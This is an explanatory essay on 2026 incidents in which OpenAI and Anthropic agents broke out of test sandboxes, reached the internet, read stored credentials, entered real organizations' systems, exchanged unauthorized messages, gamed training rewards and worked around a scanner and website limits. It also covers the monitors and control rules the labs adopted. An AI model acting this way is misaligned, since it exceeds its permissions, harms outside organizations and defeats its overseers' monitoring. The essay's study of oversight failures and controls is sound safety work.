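In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders handling the response either did not know about the messages between agents or did not understand what the messages meant. Agents found another way to reach the internet within 48 hours of the rebuild. This is roughly what Anderson would have predicted in 1972 for a system whose owner fixes only the known flaws.

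If a laboratory misses the early signs of bad behavior during training, the model may also learn that behavior. An insurer does not face this further risk when a clerk overlooks a bad payment, and only loses money once. OpenAI trains its models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that the model had increasingly probed the systems around it as training went on, and that the scoring had sometimes rewarded this.

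The shutdown was also slow. On July 19 a security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords and keys. Some belonged to the security tool, so the same intrusion threatened both the research systems and the software monitoring them, a potential common-cause failure. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models, but it found another saved version to shut down on July 29, ten days after the alert.

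### What OpenAI changed

Many research runs used the same login to the service that supplied agents with software packages, a weakness similar to the insurer's. OpenAI removed that login from new work in early July and later removed the whole service from the research environment.

OpenAI also isolated its tests more strictly. Code written by a high-risk model must now run inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Separate network controls apply at the sandbox and at the larger computing cluster. Cutting off direct internet access had not been enough, because agents could still reach shared services that had their own connections. OpenAI is therefore isolating, restricting or replacing those services too. The insurer's mainframe has the same problem with side routes, but OpenAI's agents searched for the routes themselves.

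Monitoring is now compulsory for every test and every reinforcement learning run in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For Astra, a stronger model then in development, monitoring covers all tool use. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger, more expensive AI models, which examine the monitored model's actions and available reasoning.

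This is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it watches, though the figure varies widely. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* describes that as a fifth of the machine, but it is nearer a sixth. For every 100 chips that run models, another 20 monitor them, so monitoring takes this share of the total:

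20 ÷ 120 ≈ 17%

OpenAI also changed its rule for responding to alerts. In June, the test continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The company now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. This rule resembles Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of refusing whatever nobody has explicitly permitted.

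If OpenAI had treated the June alert as one of the most serious, the new rule would have stopped that test, because staff had confirmed that the activity was real. A pause half an hour after the July 19 alert would have come more than two hours before agents read the stored passwords. But staff might have given either alert a lower rating. An agent can also do serious damage in much less than an hour. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown in severe cases and ending a test if nobody answers the page.

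The company is also deciding who may approve restarting a run and who may stop one, a role that Carlucci and colleagues had found missing from developers' published rules.

While making these changes, OpenAI first paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other jobs could not restart until engineers had moved them to the new environment. The engineers moved safety research first. OpenAI says the interruptions caused great cost and delay but gives no total.

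In a separate case, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model took a series of steps to get past a scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so the company rebuilt its monitoring to judge the whole sequence. The insurer's gateway would have to do the same to notice a £2,000 claim paid in four parts.

### Anthropic's repairs before July

Three months before its disclosure, Anthropic had begun large repairs, including one to its training environments. Each environment consists of a practice task for a model and the software that runs and scores the task. If the scoring has a loophole, the model can earn a reward by cheating, and training then makes it more likely to cheat.

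By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company's automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and problems had begun to appear faster than they were fixed. Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. It tries hard to avoid this because, as Baker and colleagues found at OpenAI, such training can teach a model to hide its reasoning. Engineers traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems caused by accumulated messy code, the kind of technical debt that Sculley and colleagues described at Google.

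In April Anthropic froze all changes to these production environments for about a month and overhauled the software underneath them. Every environment must now follow an agreed specification. The company rebuilt its review process, asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including loopholes and broken tasks.

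Some flawed environments still passed review, partly because reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. The clerks who approve the insurer's payments could also dismiss correct warnings.

To see how much the flaws mattered, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments with loopholes. In simulated tests, the model was willing to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several public models did. The experiment shows that flawed environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it exaggerates the effect of a normal training run because Anthropic chose environments it already knew were flawed.

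Engineers can undo training, which is an advantage it has over a mainframe. In February Anthropic saw signs that a model in training was gaming its rewards, so it discarded only the last three days of training, went back to a saved version, and changed the environments before continuing.

In early April Anthropic also began a company-wide effort to improve security. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If each of those engineers spent two months on it, the total would be 25 years of work:

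150 × 2 ÷ 12 = 25

A company with five engineers would need five years to do the same amount of work. Its systems would be smaller, but this may be why ordinary organizations so often use a gateway instead.

Anthropic's systems gained several features that the insurer's mainframe lacks. Fewer people and programs now have permanent access to model weights and customer data. Internal services must verify each other's identity before they communicate. The computing clusters block all outgoing traffic unless somebody has allowed it, a restriction that is hard to impose on a system already in use. Anthropic also retired legacy configurations and shared internal services instead of securing them.

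### What those repairs missed

In this work, the laboratories overlooked the tests, especially those that outside companies ran. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review found six runs in which a model had entered the systems of a real organization, the earliest of them in April. Three organizations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed.

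Anthropic concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environments. When the configuration was wrong, little else could prevent harm. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments, and because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither knew about the error.

Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally it only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards. Sampling works poorly for rare events. Suppose a company had checked a random 1% of those 141,006 runs. The chance of including at least one of the six would have been:

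1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

In August Anthropic found a set of records that its full review had missed, and in them a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records, picked out 9.2 million for a model to examine, and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A company can run such a search only if it has kept the records, so the insurer could not do the same for its mainframe.

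Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. Before restarting them, it built a classifier that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This automatic response is faster than OpenAI's 30-minute rule because it doesn't wait for a person to decide. It suits tests well because a false alarm usually interrupts only one run.

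The company also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Before using the classifier in those environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or an improved classifier.

Other changes took little effort. Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed, and to tell the model what it may and may not touch. They should also check that the task has a solution, because an agent that cannot succeed tends to look for another way to complete the task. OpenAI's figures support this advice. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test behind its incident, yet those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. Agents may have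 sent more messages about the unsolved tasks partly because they worked on them for longer, but checking that a task is possible takes little effort either way.

Anthropic then tried its monitors on the three incidents from July. The new classifier caught the behaviour reliably. The auto-mode classifier that protects users of Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that read the records afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the model's written reasoning led them to wrongly treat its environment as a simulation. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in July, when it relied partly on what the models had written about their beliefs and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour reckless.

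Three incidents are too few to estimate a success rate, but this result should lower confidence in OpenAI's claim about its own monitors, which also read models' reasoning. A monitor that checks whether an action crossed a boundary does not depend on the agent's explanation for crossing it.

### Live internet access

In October 2026 Anthropic reported more unintended actions by its models. In tests and in internal use, they had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites, some of which belonged to the US government (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

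Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal tests. It also promised better monitoring and more frequent reports on its models' behaviour, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). In August the company had turned off internet access by default for cybersecurity tests. The October cases showed that an ordinary task on a website could also affect outsiders.

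Removing the connection is a crude control, but it doesn't require a monitor that can interpret the agent's actions. However, a model may behave differently without access to the real web. Testers could use saved copies of websites, so that forms the agent submits don't reach a real site, much as the insurer could give its agent exported claim files. The suspension doesn't cover the agents employees use in their daily work, so Anthropic still needs other controls for those.

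### The two companies compared

Both companies watched their products and everyday coding more closely than their tests.

| What oversight needs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Removed a login that many research runs shared | Cut permanent access and made services verify each other |
| Checkpoint | Added two separate layers of network control | Added a classifier that blocks an action before it runs |
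| Record | Extended monitoring to all tool-using tests of its most capable models | Searched 481 million old records and expanded its monitoring |
| Way to stop | Told staff to pause unless they can rule out a serious alert | Made the classifier end the task |
| Way to undo | Rebuilt its own damaged systems | Can return a model in training to an earlier version |

Neither company could undo what its models had done in other organizations' systems. They could only notify the owners and help with repairs.

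Coverage of everyday coding was also less complete than it might sound, at least at Anthropic. A blog analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists how much internal traffic the company's monitors sampled. One monitor read all the reasoning from common agent software, but only the model's side of the conversation. A fuller monitor read 25% of the important actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that used tools. At 0.2%, an agent would have to misbehave in about 350 separate exchanges before the chance that this monitor had read even one of them reached a half:

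1 − 0.998³⁵⁰ ≈ 50%

At 25%, eight exchanges would give it a 90% chance. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

OpenAI first stopped work, then moved it to a new environment that replaced parts of the old one, and added monitoring as a compensating control for the safeguards it had to leave off during tests. Anthropic took these steps in almost the reverse order. It spent the spring replacing old software, then added a compensating control and held back some work when it learned that the repairs had not covered its tests. It held back again in October by removing internet access. Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, so these halts were voluntary.

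It was too late for either company to build oversight in from the start, but both applied the idea to new work. Anthropic's specification for training environments resembles Google's decision to write new Android code in a safer language. Both companies also changed how they train models. This is closer to what Russell wants, although nobody can yet prove that a trained model will stay within its limits.

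The two cases don't show which approach works best, because each company changed many things at once. If OpenAI has no further breach, the reason could be the new walls, the monitors, the changes in training or luck. Neither company published what the work cost, so nobody can compare it with the cost of adding the same controls a year earlier. The incidents also came from models with reduced safeguards that had been told to break into something, so they are a poor guide to how often an insurer's agent, told to pay claims, would look for a way around its gateway. The incidents do show that a capable agent can find a gap its owner has forgotten, and that even a skilled, well-funded owner may not look in the right place.

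### What outsiders can check

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the part of the incident from July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the slow response on July 19. The reviewers could explain how the agents behaved, but not why staff let the tests continue. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader, as it includes records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first and can be extended if both sides agree.

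Governments can demand information that a company would not volunteer. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

European regulators may learn less, because the main model in OpenAI's incident was for internal research only. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it. If they do not, the rules, like the companies' monitoring, would cover the models that customers use but miss one that a laboratory kept for itself.
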